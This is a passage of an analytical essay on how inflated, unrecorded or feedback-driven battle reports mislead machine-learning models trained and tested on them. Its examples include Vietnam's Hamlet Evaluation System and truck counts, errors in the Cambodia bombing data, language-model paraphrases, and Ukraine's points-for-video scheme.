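The model receives a description of an engagement and gives a probability that its label is "success". Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the probability moves away from the label. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy data, restates the standard result that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the observed labels. If units report success in 72 per cent of a certain kind of engagement, training pushes the model's probability for that kind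 towards 72 per cent, however many really succeeded.

### Why random mistakes do little harm

Suppose tired clerks enter a share *e* of all results the wrong way round, at random. A model with true accuracy *a* agrees with a label if both are right, which happens in *a*(1 − *e*) of cases, or if both are wrong, which happens in (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding these gives

measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *a*

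With *e* = 0.2, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 62 per cent. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher as long as *e* is below one half. At exactly one half, every model scores 50 per cent, and above that the worse model scores higher.

Random mistakes still shrink the gap between the two models from 20 points to 12, so an evaluator needs roughly three times as many test cases to be equally sure which is better. Training also needs more data, but with enough of it the model's best guess for each case doesn't change.

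*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a paper on generating tests with language models, has a more general formula that shows what the reassuring result depends on. If a share *K* of the labels is wrong, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *K*) × accuracy on correct labels + *K* × *p*

where *p* is the chance that the model matches a wrong label. The paper assumes the same *p* for every model, which keeps the ranking intact. But a model that has learned the reporters' mistakes has a much higher *p*.

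Suppose again that 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. The model with 90 per cent accuracy still scores 74. A second model is right on only 70 per cent of the correctly labelled cases but reproduces every wrong label, so it scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76. Its true accuracy is 56 per cent, yet the evaluator would choose it. A model can learn inflation because it has a pattern, but no model can learn the clerks' random slips, because nothing about an engagement predicts them.

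### When units report most failures as successes

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 engagements succeed, and that units report 60 per cent of the failures as successes.

| | Reported as success | Reported as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Failed | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A model that is always right matches the reports on the 300 true successes and the 280 honestly reported failures, so it scores 58 per cent. A model that always predicts success matches all 720 reported successes and scores 72 per cent, although its true accuracy is only 30 per cent.

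Let *S* be the number of real successes, *F* the number of real failures, and *i* the share of failures that units report as successes. The perfect model matches *S* + (1 − *i*)*F* labels, and the always-success model matches *S* + *iF*. The always-success model therefore scores higher whenever units misreport more than half of their failures (*i* > ½), regardless of the number of real successes.

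More capable models have the same problem. Even a model that could recognise every failure would estimate a 60 per cent chance that each one was labelled "success", because 60 per cent of failures are labelled that way. With the usual 50 per cent cut-off, it would predict success for all 1,000 engagements.

Milder inflation also does damage, though it's harder to notice. If an engagement has a true chance *t* of success, the model learns

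learned chance = *t* + *i* × (1 − *t*)

If units report 40 per cent of their failures as successes, a model trained on those reports will estimate a 50 per cent chance of success for an engagement whose true chance is one in six. A planner would read any higher estimate as "more likely than not". A test against the same reports would still seem sound, because a perfect model would score 72 per cent and a model that always predicts success would score 58 per cent.

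A model trained on reports inflated in this simple way can still learn to rank cases correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a physics paper on telling gamma rays from other particles, explains that this is possible if the error rate depends only on the true class, and that just the cut-off is wrong. In the example, the model learns to give successes a 100 per cent chance and failures 60 per cent, so moving the cut-off to 80 per cent would separate them perfectly. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking. A system trained on inflated reports might therefore be good at choosing the most promising of ten targets but still greatly overstate the chance of hitting any of them.

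To move the cut-off to the right place, the developer has to know *i*, which the reports don't contain. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) describes a test for whether errors affect one class more than the other, but even this test needs at least one "anchor point", an example whose true probability the developer knows from another source.

A commander's experience is a poor substitute for checking a model's output against reality. Pfaff points out that when users can't make that check, their trust depends almost entirely on how well the output fits their own experience. A commander who has spent a year reading inflated reports may find a model trained on them convincing because its output matches those reports.

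### When some units inflate more than others

The same 1,000 engagements can be split between two battalions that fight equally well, each with 500 engagements and 150 successes. Battalion A misreports 30 per cent of its failures and battalion B misreports 90 per cent, so 60 per cent of all failures are still misreported.

| Model | Agreement with the reports | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 58% | 100% |
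| Always predicts success | 72% | 30% |
| Right about A, always predicts success for B | 86% | 65% |

The model with the highest score has learned which battalion inflates its reports more. Battalions A and B both succeed in 30 per cent of their engagements, but A reports success in 51 per cent and B in 93 per cent. Software that used the reported figures to suggest which battalion to send, or whose tactics to copy, would choose B.

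The model also ranks cases in the wrong order. It assigns a 90 per cent chance of success to an engagement in which battalion B is certain to fail, but only 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 86 per cent, to one in which A has a true 80 per cent chance. No single cut-off can fix this, so the developer needs a separate misreporting rate for each battalion.

Deleting the battalions' names may not help, because the model can often use the district, the date or the phrases a unit's clerks prefer to infer who wrote a report. A model trained on American commanders' ratings of their partner forces could also learn to predict improvement from the date, because commanders tended to give higher ratings as their own tours ended.

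These rates are invented, so the arithmetic shows what follows from a given rate of misreporting, not what any fielded system has learned.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A model can learn the wrong odds even if every report is true. Suppose units in the same 1,000 engagements never lie, but write up 90 per cent of their successes and only 30 per cent of their failures. The file then holds 270 successes and 210 failures, a success rate of 56 per cent instead of 30. In general,

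learned odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

Here the ratio is three, so an attack with an even chance looks like a three-to-one favourite. A model that always predicted the outcome correctly would score 100 per cent on this file, since no label is false. The error appears only in cases whose outcome is uncertain, which are the cases planners need help with.

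Some gaps are less harmful. If a unit writes up fewer night fights than day fights, but omits successes and failures at the same rate, the model can still learn the correct odds of success in night fights, though from fewer examples.

The closest well-studied problem is in predictive policing, where software forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with artificial crime data for Bogotá. The experimenters removed crimes from the data according to how often victims in each district go to the police, then ran two forecasting models on the rest. Both models predicted too few hot spots in the districts where victims seldom reported crimes. The data contained no arrests, so the error came from underreporting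 by victims and not from biased policing.

In war, the enemy also affects what goes unrecorded. Probasco and colleagues note that some adversaries avoid intelligence collection better than others, and that some deceive. A model's training data may therefore contain the fewest examples of the opponents who are hardest to beat.

A decision support system can also create gaps in the data. If it advises against an attack and the commander agrees, nobody finds out whether the attack would have worked. Someone may report the failure if the system wrongly recommends an attack, but there is no result to report if it wrongly advises against one. A developer who retrains the system on its own record will see mostly the attacks it favoured.

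### When advice decides where the next data comes from

Suppose two villages each have ten guerrilla incidents a month, and a single patrol records half the incidents in whichever village it visits. In the first month it visits village A and records five. Each month after that, software sends the patrol to the village with more recorded incidents, which is always A. After a year the record shows 60 incidents in A and none in B. The record would be the same if B had twice as many incidents as A.

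Reports from residents help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose residents of both villages report a fifth of all incidents, and the patrol adds five more records in A. Village A then produces seven records a month, so B would need more than 35 incidents a month before the software moved the patrol there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proved a related result with a mathematical model. In the model, police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents only weakened this feedback loop, but changing which data reached the software removed it.

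PredPol, an American program, forecasts crime with a method researchers developed for earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that the method suits earthquakes better because "you have seismographs everywhere". A seismograph records an earthquake whether or not anyone expected it, but police discover some crimes only because officers are present. PredPol sets its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data, so the patrols it recommends in spring can influence its forecasts for summer.

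Semsar and colleagues also review an experiment by Chapman and colleagues, who fed PredPol artificial crimes scattered evenly at random. The experimenters simulated sending police to the ten top-ranked areas for 48 days, and clear hot spots appeared even though the artificial crimes had none. When they switched off the feedback, no hot spots formed.

Semsar and colleagues simulated several policing methods for 300 days using Baltimore's crime records. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland had sent them to minority and low-income areas. An evaluator therefore can't assume the direction of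 a loop's bias, or that hot-spot policing is free of loops.

There is less evidence from real policing. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when PredPol's type of model chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where police became concentrated after long use of the model, when a feedback loop should matter most.

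### How a rounded score steered bombing in Vietnam

The Hamlet Evaluation System was part of a real military feedback loop. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, studied the revised version, in which a computer calculated hamlets' security grades from advisers' answers. Air planners in 1970–72 considered these grades, along with troop locations and other factors, when they allocated strikes in advance.

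It is usually hard to tell whether bombing makes a place less secure, because planners bomb places that are already insecure. Dell and Querubin used a computer's rounding to address this problem. The computer calculated component scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into an overall grade. A component score of 4.4999 became a 4, and 4.5001 became a 5. Two nearly identical hamlets could therefore get different grades, and planners saw only the grades.

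The unrounded scores had never left the computer's memory. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from surviving data tapes and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They then compared hamlets that scored just below a rounding threshold with hamlets that scored just above one.

In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets that scored just below a cutoff than for those just above it. The average was 28 per cent. The two groups had been bombed at similar rates beforehand, and the score had no detectable effect on where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went. In 1969, when the computer produced the scores but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a cutoff made no difference to the strikes. The grade itself therefore very probably caused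 the extra strikes.

The strikes backfired. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount had these effects:

| Outcome | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vietcong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Active Vietcong political organisation | +25 |
| Vietcong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
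| Access to primary school | −16 |

Worse security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made more bombing likely. The bombs changed the hamlet itself, whereas patrols in the policing loop mainly change what the police see. The next score could record the decline accurately, but it did not show that bombing had caused it, so planners could read the score as a reason to bomb again. A model trained to imitate their decisions would probably learn to recommend strikes on hamlets that earlier strikes had made insecure, even if every adviser had answered honestly.

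The lines were somewhat arbitrary. The designers had asked field officers how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet, and got widely varying estimates. They dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. One wrong answer from an adviser could have moved a hamlet across a line, and planners could not have seen how close to the line it had been.

The estimates apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade, not to places where good intelligence would have led to a strike anyway. Many of the outcomes come from the advisers, who might have reported less Vietcong activity to show that bombing worked, or more to justify it. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in the armed forces' own records and in opinion surveys, which makes such misreporting less likely to explain the result.

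### Language models that rewrite reports

A report may pass through a language model before anyone adds it to a database. TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* describes Pentagon officials drafting reports to Congress with GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 and has an estimated 1.5 million daily users. How much combat units use such tools for field reports isn't public, so the best evidence comes from medicine, journalism, disaster relief and policing.

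Language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had mentioned a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase named it as the cause. Depending on the model, 30 to 49 per cent of rewrites changed the level of certainty. Most models raised it more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in medical text.

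The changes sometimes build up with each rewrite. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology sentences, 20 per cent were more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. A body count also changed hands five times between a company and MACV. Captain O'Mera's doubts about one body count were not passed up the chain with it. A language model could drop doubts like his even after someone had written them down.

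The danger may be smaller with longer texts. When the models handled whole radiology reports instead of single sentences, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of the statements, although Belem and colleagues validated that measurement less thoroughly. Larger models from the same families did not consistently do better. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but roughly 40 per cent of the rewritten science sentences still changed in certainty. The instruction mostly made a systematic error more random, which helps someone who averages many reports but not a commander who reads one.

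Much of the damage comes from summarising summaries. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of machine translation introduced more distortion. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models that used a series of notes to pass on what they had learned. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each note from the original record. By the same logic, a division's summary should be safer if the software reads the patrols' reports instead of the brigades' summaries.

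Models can also omit the source of a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, questioned three AI tools about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Unsupported statements appeared in 40 per cent of answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and in 13 per cent of those from NotebookLM, which cites its sources. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they dropped an attribution, presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. The study covered only 40 answers from mid-2025 versions, so the rates are rough. In a military summary, the same mistake would turn "the brigade claims 12 dead" into "12 enemy soldiers died".

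A summary can be faithful to its sources and still mislead. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 121 professional disaster reports with 261 that language models had written from social media posts. On Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones. But for the three main disasters, machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the official figures published the same day. They were also less likely than professional reports to give details such as their date and issuing organisation.

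Between 85 and 90 per cent of the models' numbers matched figures in that day's posts, so the models had not made up most of them. Most of the official figures were missing from the posts, so a better model could not have recovered them either. Kumar also found that the more complete machine reports scored lower on a common measure of similarity to professional reports. An evaluator who scored a military summariser by its resemblance to staff reports could likewise mark down more complete summaries.

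Software may also erase the evidence of its own part in a report. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that it does not keep the first draft (EFF, 2025). Once an officer has pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nobody can establish which words the software wrote. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years of approving reports, could identify AI-assisted ones no better than chance. According to EFF, California has since passed a law requiring departments to keep the first draft.

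Without that draft, an evaluator can't trace a statement back to the person who saw the event. Two reports of the same fight may agree because both officers saw the same thing, or because one model filled the same gap in both. If developers later train a new model on such reports, it will learn partly from the old model's guesses.

Designers can keep a record of how doubtful each claim is. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes software that scores each post for plausibility and confidence, and includes both scores in the finished report. The scores are a model's own estimates and could be wrong, but they let later readers see which claims were doubtful. Professional intelligence work has a stricter standard, which requires a traceable source for every claim, accurate confidence levels, and a way for readers to see where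 sources disagree. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on AI systems for this work and found none shown to fully meet that standard.

### When pooled reports expose a false one

The same ability to find patterns can help an evaluator catch bad reports. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested this on photographs. In some categories, 40 per cent of the training pictures were labelled as a similar category, so many trucks were labelled "automobile". The method used the trained model to rate how suspicious each label was. In random pairs of one wrong and one right label, it rated the wrong one more suspicious about 99 per cent of the time on one set of images and 94 per cent on another.

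This worked even though the errors were all in the same direction, because 60 per cent of the trucks still had the right label and the photographs had not changed. If 60 per cent had carried the wrong label, the model would have learned that trucks are automobiles, and the correct labels would have looked like mistakes. Similarly, a model trained on battle reports will learn the inflated results once more than half of the reports are inflated. These reports are also harder to audit than photographs if the same officer describes the fight and reports the result, since he can distort both.

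Pooling several reports of the same event has a similar limit. If three observers make independent mistakes and each is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time.

An evaluator could check units against each other by training a model on the reports of every battalion but one, then comparing its predictions with what that battalion reported. Battalion B would stand out, because it reports success in 93 per cent of its engagements and a model trained on battalion A's reports would predict 51 per cent. The gap shows that the two battalions report differently, but not that A's reports are honest, and A's true success rate was only 30 per cent. If nine battalions in ten reported as B does, the check would flag A instead.

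The check also assumes that the units face similar conditions. A battalion with an unusually high success rate may have the easiest district. The software can point an investigator to the right files, but the investigator still has to find out why the numbers differ.

Pooling sources helps an evaluator most when at least one of them is outside the reporters' control. In Operation Speedy Express, comparing the number of captured weapons with the number of claimed dead was enough to raise doubts. Software could make that comparison for every operation in a war, including small ones nobody would have time to check by hand.

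Dell and Querubin pooled their sources in much this way. They used the advisers' answers alongside surveys by Vietnamese interviewers and military records that other people had collected. They considered the military figures for attacks and American casualties well measured, but not the body count.

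## Checking data recorded by machines and cameras

Sources outside the reporters' control were scarce in Vietnam, but cameras and sensors now record large parts of some wars. Some people would therefore say that worrying about field reports is out of date. They would argue that a battalion commander could invent a body count because nobody at headquarters had seen the fight, whereas a drone films its own attack, and an analyst who has never met the pilot decides from the video whether the drone hit anything. If developers train and test their systems on such recordings, the argument goes, soldiers' reasons for exaggerating no longer matter, because nobody is relying on their word.

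Ukraine's government makes a similar case. Petriv (2026), in *Ukraine's Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says*, reports 819,737 strikes that year, all confirmed by video. According to the President of Ukraine's website (2026), Volodymyr Zelenskyy thanked the drone units for verifying their results and sending prompt, reliable information.

The argument is right that recordings can stop people from inventing results. Schwarzkopf could not have sent a video of 250 bodies that nobody had counted. But the brigade that fired at radar echoes near Cu Chi also had a machine's record, and the brigade still reported 12 dead where the ground was empty. Whether a recording can replace a report depends on what the machine recorded and what people concluded from it.

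### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From 1968 to 1972, American aircraft hunted trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the South. They had help from an electronic system called Igloo White. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes its parts, which worked together like this:

1. Aircraft drop sensors along the roads to pick up sounds and vibrations.
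2. Another aircraft circles overhead and relays the signals.
3. A computer centre in Thailand works out where the trucks are.
4. The centre passes the position to commanders, who send aircraft to attack.
5. The crews report how many trucks they destroyed or damaged.

The ground sensors could show that trucks were coming, but not what happened to them. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, reports that the sensors detected trucks fairly well. General William McBride, a former commander of the centre, watched it at work in the 1970–71 dry season and concluded that it was tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes. But the sensors could only monitor roads that the Americans had already found. Nalty adds that the North Vietnamese could destroy or avoid the sensors, or perhaps fool them by playing a recording of truck noises, so that even a working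 sensor would detect the sound of trucks where there were none.

At night, some crews bombed positions calculated from the sensor signals. General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations, doubted that anyone could prove this technique had "killed a single truck".

The most successful aircraft by the official count was the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with side-firing guns and night cameras to aim them. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks in the 1970–71 season, and credited the AC-130 with 12,741 of them. That count depended heavily on the definition of a destroyed truck. Officially, it was one that nobody could use or repair, but the gunship crews used a looser rule, which the Air Force tightened the day after the season ended.

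| What the crew saw | Until 30 April 1971 | From 1 May 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck explodes or keeps burning | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Direct hit by a 40 mm shell, no fire | Destroyed | Damaged |
| Direct hit by a 20 mm shell, no fire | Damaged | Damaged |
| 40 mm shell lands just short, no fire | Damaged | Not counted |

Under the old rule, a truck counted as destroyed even if its load of rice had absorbed most of the blast and a mechanic could get it running again. At a conference in April 1971, commanders, staff officers and gunship crews concluded that the crews were reporting honestly but the rule was doubtful. The Air Force then tested it by sending a gunship against eight salvage trucks on a firing range. The gunship hit all but one, and the trucks that carried fuel burned. Other direct hits caused anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage, and near misses did little except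 puncture tyres. But the muddy ground may have smothered the shells that missed, and they might have done more harm on a dry road in Laos.

Nalty writes that the new rule took only about 1,500 trucks off the season's total. The drop was probably small because the total combined destroyed and damaged trucks, so a truck reclassified from "destroyed" to "damaged" still counted. Anyone who saw only the total would have missed most of the change.

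### How far the truck claims could be trusted

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) gives the Air Force's claims for four dry seasons. It also reports that, according to a 1971 Senate staff report, most officials discounted the claims by about 30 per cent, while the intelligence agencies cut pilots' claims by as much as 75 per cent. Applying those discounts to every season would give the following figures.

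| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% cut | After a 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 1971–72 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |

An Air Force Magazine article quoted in flyingpenguin's *USAF Operation Igloo White* attributes the larger cut to the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and calls their formula arbitrary. According to the article, "Operations tended to claim too much; Intelligence tended to validate too little." The formula also didn't help identify trends, because a fixed discount leaves the claims for 1970–71 at twice those of the year before, whatever had happened on the trail.

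Analysts at the computer centre estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. If the 1970–71 claims were correct, American aircraft hit that whole fleet six times over in under seven months. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, said that claims were sometimes twice the enemy's entire stock of trucks.

The claims were possible. North Vietnam imported between 4,500 and 8,000 trucks a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it could repair damaged ones, which American aircraft could then damage again. But in that case, 20,000 successful attacks would not mean 20,000 fewer trucks. A developer training a model to estimate the enemy's remaining transport would need to know how many different trucks the aircraft had hit, and the records did not identify individual trucks.

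Some gunship crews taped the footage from their night cameras so that others could check their claims. Nalty reports that interpreters who studied the tapes could confirm no more than half of the reported hits on trucks, because fires and explosions blinded the cameras. The unconfirmed hits may still have been real, so the tapes set a lower limit on the number of hits. Even a confirmed hit did not show that the truck was beyond repair.

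Officers who knew the campaign well disagreed about whether the counts of destroyed trucks could be trusted. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said the trucks his people claimed had been destroyed, because a truck that did not explode or burn "wasn't a kill". His test was stricter than the one the AC-130 crews used until May 1971. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who served in an air control centre, called the totals "impossible to prove".

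Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. The Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons entering Laos in the 1970–71 season had reached their destination. Momyer later thought it was about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analysed the war for the secretary of defense, judged that over the whole campaign more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. Herman Gilster, an Air Force operations analyst, argued instead that deliveries had fallen sharply in 1970–71 and 1971–72. The campaign's own analysts disagreed about whether most of the supplies had arrived, even though it had some of the most advanced sensors of its day.

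The drop in claims from 20,000 to 10,000 in the last season is just as hard to interpret, because the Air Force had tightened its rule for counting claims and anti-aircraft missiles had driven the gunships away from busy parts of the trail. A model trained on the yearly totals might estimate from the drop that there were fewer trucks.

### How a computer multiplied the bombs on Cambodia

The US military's computer records produced the disavowed total of 2,756,941 tons of bombs dropped on Cambodia, about five times the corrected figure. This happened even though the weight of bombs should be easier to record than the damage they did, because each type of bomb has a known weight and a computer can add up the loads.

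Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan published the high figure in 2006 in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine. *Making More Enemies than We Kill* (Kiernan and Owen, 2015) describes how the mistake came about. Kiernan had published a good estimate, 539,000 tons, in 1989, long before he worked with the database. The figure he and Owen replaced it with was wrong, although it came from a much more detailed source.

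Holly High, an anthropologist, had made a similar mistake about Laos, suggesting in 2008 that the tonnage might be 5.7 million tonnes instead of the usual two million. Working with computer scientists on the original files, she noticed that every load weight in one of the two main databases ended in a zero, which would not happen with real loads. She concluded that somebody had multiplied the whole field by ten. When she divided it by ten, the totals matched other published figures. Owen and Kiernan corrected their estimate in 2010 after she told them about the error. High, Curran and Robinson (2014), in *Electronic Records of the Air War Over Southeast Asia*, likewise found tonnages close to those in older accounts.

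A tenfold error in every record should have produced a total of about five million tons, not 2.7 million. High also found that records were missing for some months, which may explain part of the difference, but Kiernan and Owen say they can't account for it without seeing her database.

The average load would not have exposed the error. Open Development Cambodia's *US bombing in Cambodia (1965-1975)*, a public version of the data, gives 2,757,107 tons for 231,467 sorties, or about 12 tons each. That looks plausible because a B-52 could carry up to 27 tons, but the same page lists single sorties carrying as much as "several thousand tons", which would take more than a hundred B-52s. An evaluator has to check individual records as well as totals and averages, because a mixture of small and impossible loads can produce a believable average.

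The dataset's description on that page still gives the high tonnage, although the details were last updated in 2017, seven years after Owen and Kiernan had withdrawn their total. A developer who downloaded the file without reading the later articles could train a model on the error. Other parts of the file may still be useful, because a wrong weight does not make a bomb's recorded position wrong. According to Open Development Cambodia, the US embassy released the data to help Cambodia clear unexploded bombs.

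Deliberate errors, such as those in the falsified records of the secret bombing, are harder to find. The multiplied weights were noticeable because their zeros made a strange pattern, but an officer who enters a false target can make the entry look like any other. High thought the database probably understated the bombing, but that nobody could tell by how much from the database alone.

### Ukraine's points for filmed hits

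Ukraine's ePoints scheme gives military units points for each enemy soldier or piece of equipment they hit, provided they have video of it. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market using combat points* says that more than 400 units ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year, an average of about 80 million each.

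In 2025, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, units uploaded their videos and analysts in Kyiv examined thousands of claims a day, classing each as "hit" or "destroyed". This is an improvement on the body count. *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that by August 2026 units were recording results in the military's DELTA system and a Ministry of Digital Transformation fund was verifying them.

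The people who check the claims therefore work outside the units that make them but still within the government. Mykhailo Fedorov set up the scheme as minister of digital transformation and now presents its results as minister of defence. A second check by someone with no stake in the totals would make the figures more convincing, although this arrangement doesn't show that the analysts are lenient.

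An exploding drone also destroys its own camera, so its video cannot show how much damage it did, a problem similar to one the gunship crews of 1971 faced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes typical footage, in which a drone chases a tank or a soldier until there is a flash and the picture turns to fuzz. The video shows that the drone reached its target, but the analyst needs film from a second drone, or a later picture, to see whether the soldier died or the tank could still move.

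The definitions are not entirely clear either. The ministry's August release counts 30,246 Russians "killed or wounded", while *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts those "killed or seriously wounded". The difference may only be loose translation, but a developer would still have to find out whether the count includes soldiers with minor wounds.

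**Duplicates.** A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. The BBC's account gives no rule for what happens when two units claim the same hit. It reports that a damaged tank earned 20 points and a destroyed one 40. If one unit damaged a tank, another destroyed it and the analysts accepted both claims, the units would earn 60 points for one tank. The second attack may be sensible, since the enemy can repair a damaged tank, but anyone who later counts the two videos as two tanks will overstate the losses.

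One soldier's complaint can't show how common this is. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. Two soldiers it quoted approved of the scheme because it replaced lost equipment and gave worn-out troops some motivation. Another doubted that points would stop men from deserting.

**Changing values.** Ukraine uses the points to direct its units as well as to reward them. It raised the value of killing a soldier from 2 points to 6 as Russia relied more on small groups attacking on foot or by motorbike. A tank was once worth as much as 20 soldiers, but in August 2025 the Inquirer reported that its value had fallen to 8 points, while a drone pilot was worth 25.

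Fedorov told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much the values affect which targets units attack. The published totals show that the mixture of targets has changed. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets with drones* dates the total of 800,000 to mid-June 2026, which makes a rough comparison possible.

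| | 2025 | January to mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed strikes | 819,737 | Over 800,000 |
| Strikes per month | About 68,000 | About 145,000 |
| Soldiers killed or seriously wounded | 240,000 | About 167,000 |
| Soldiers per month | 20,000 | About 30,000 |
| Soldiers as a share of strikes | 29% | 21% |

Strikes per month more than doubled, but casualties per month rose by only half. Strikes on drones may account for much of the difference. Units hit about 59,000 drones in August 2026 alone, compared with 32,000 strike and reconnaissance drones in all of 2025, although the two categories may not match exactly. The point values could have caused this shift, as could a larger number of Russian drones, better weapons against them, or a change in what the scheme counts. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need the date of each change in values and the number of targets available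 before and after it. Without that information, a model trained on the videos could misclassify an effect of new point values as a change in the war.

**Comparing units.** Fedorov says the points show which units and technologies get the best results, so that the army can expand their use (UNITED24 Media, 2026). This is reasonable if the comparison is fair. The Inquirer interviewed an officer whose drone battalion came first in the monthly ranking in January 2025 and sixth in May. The battalion may have become less effective, or it may have had fewer Russians to shoot at. Points also buy drones, which help a unit earn more points, so a unit on a busy part of the front could pull ahead of one on a quiet part that used its drones equally well.

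### What the footage could teach a model

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's announcements describe using the points to reward units and compare weapons, and its *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) mentions work on video verification and analytics. It is unclear from these sources whether the videos that earn points are also used to train AI models.

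A model that learns to recognise tanks could benefit greatly from thousands of checked tank videos. Some labels would still be wrong, but a second person can look at the same footage and correct them, which nobody can do for a body count that a commander made up.

The videos would be a bigger problem for a model that learns to predict whether an attack will succeed. Units have reason to upload only their hits, so a file of genuine, correctly labelled videos could still show a success rate of 100 per cent. Footage of the misses may exist, since the BBC saw dozens of live drone feeds on a screen in Fedorov's office. Developers would have to train the model on a record of all the flights instead of the videos that units chose to submit.

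Unless it is forged, video of a burning tank proves that something that looked like a tank was on fire, but not that the tank was real, that it still worked before the attack, or that no other unit has claimed it. An evaluator who wants to use the video as a label also needs the time and place, a later picture of the wreck, and a log of the attacks that units didn't submit.

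## Judging a fielded system when success is counted in strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and had struck 13,000 after a month.

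Figures such as targets found, strikes per day and staff hours saved measure output, not the effect on the enemy or on civilians. Officers can count their strikes the same evening, but the effects may take months to establish, and the enemy has good reason to hide them.

### What a count of strikes can show

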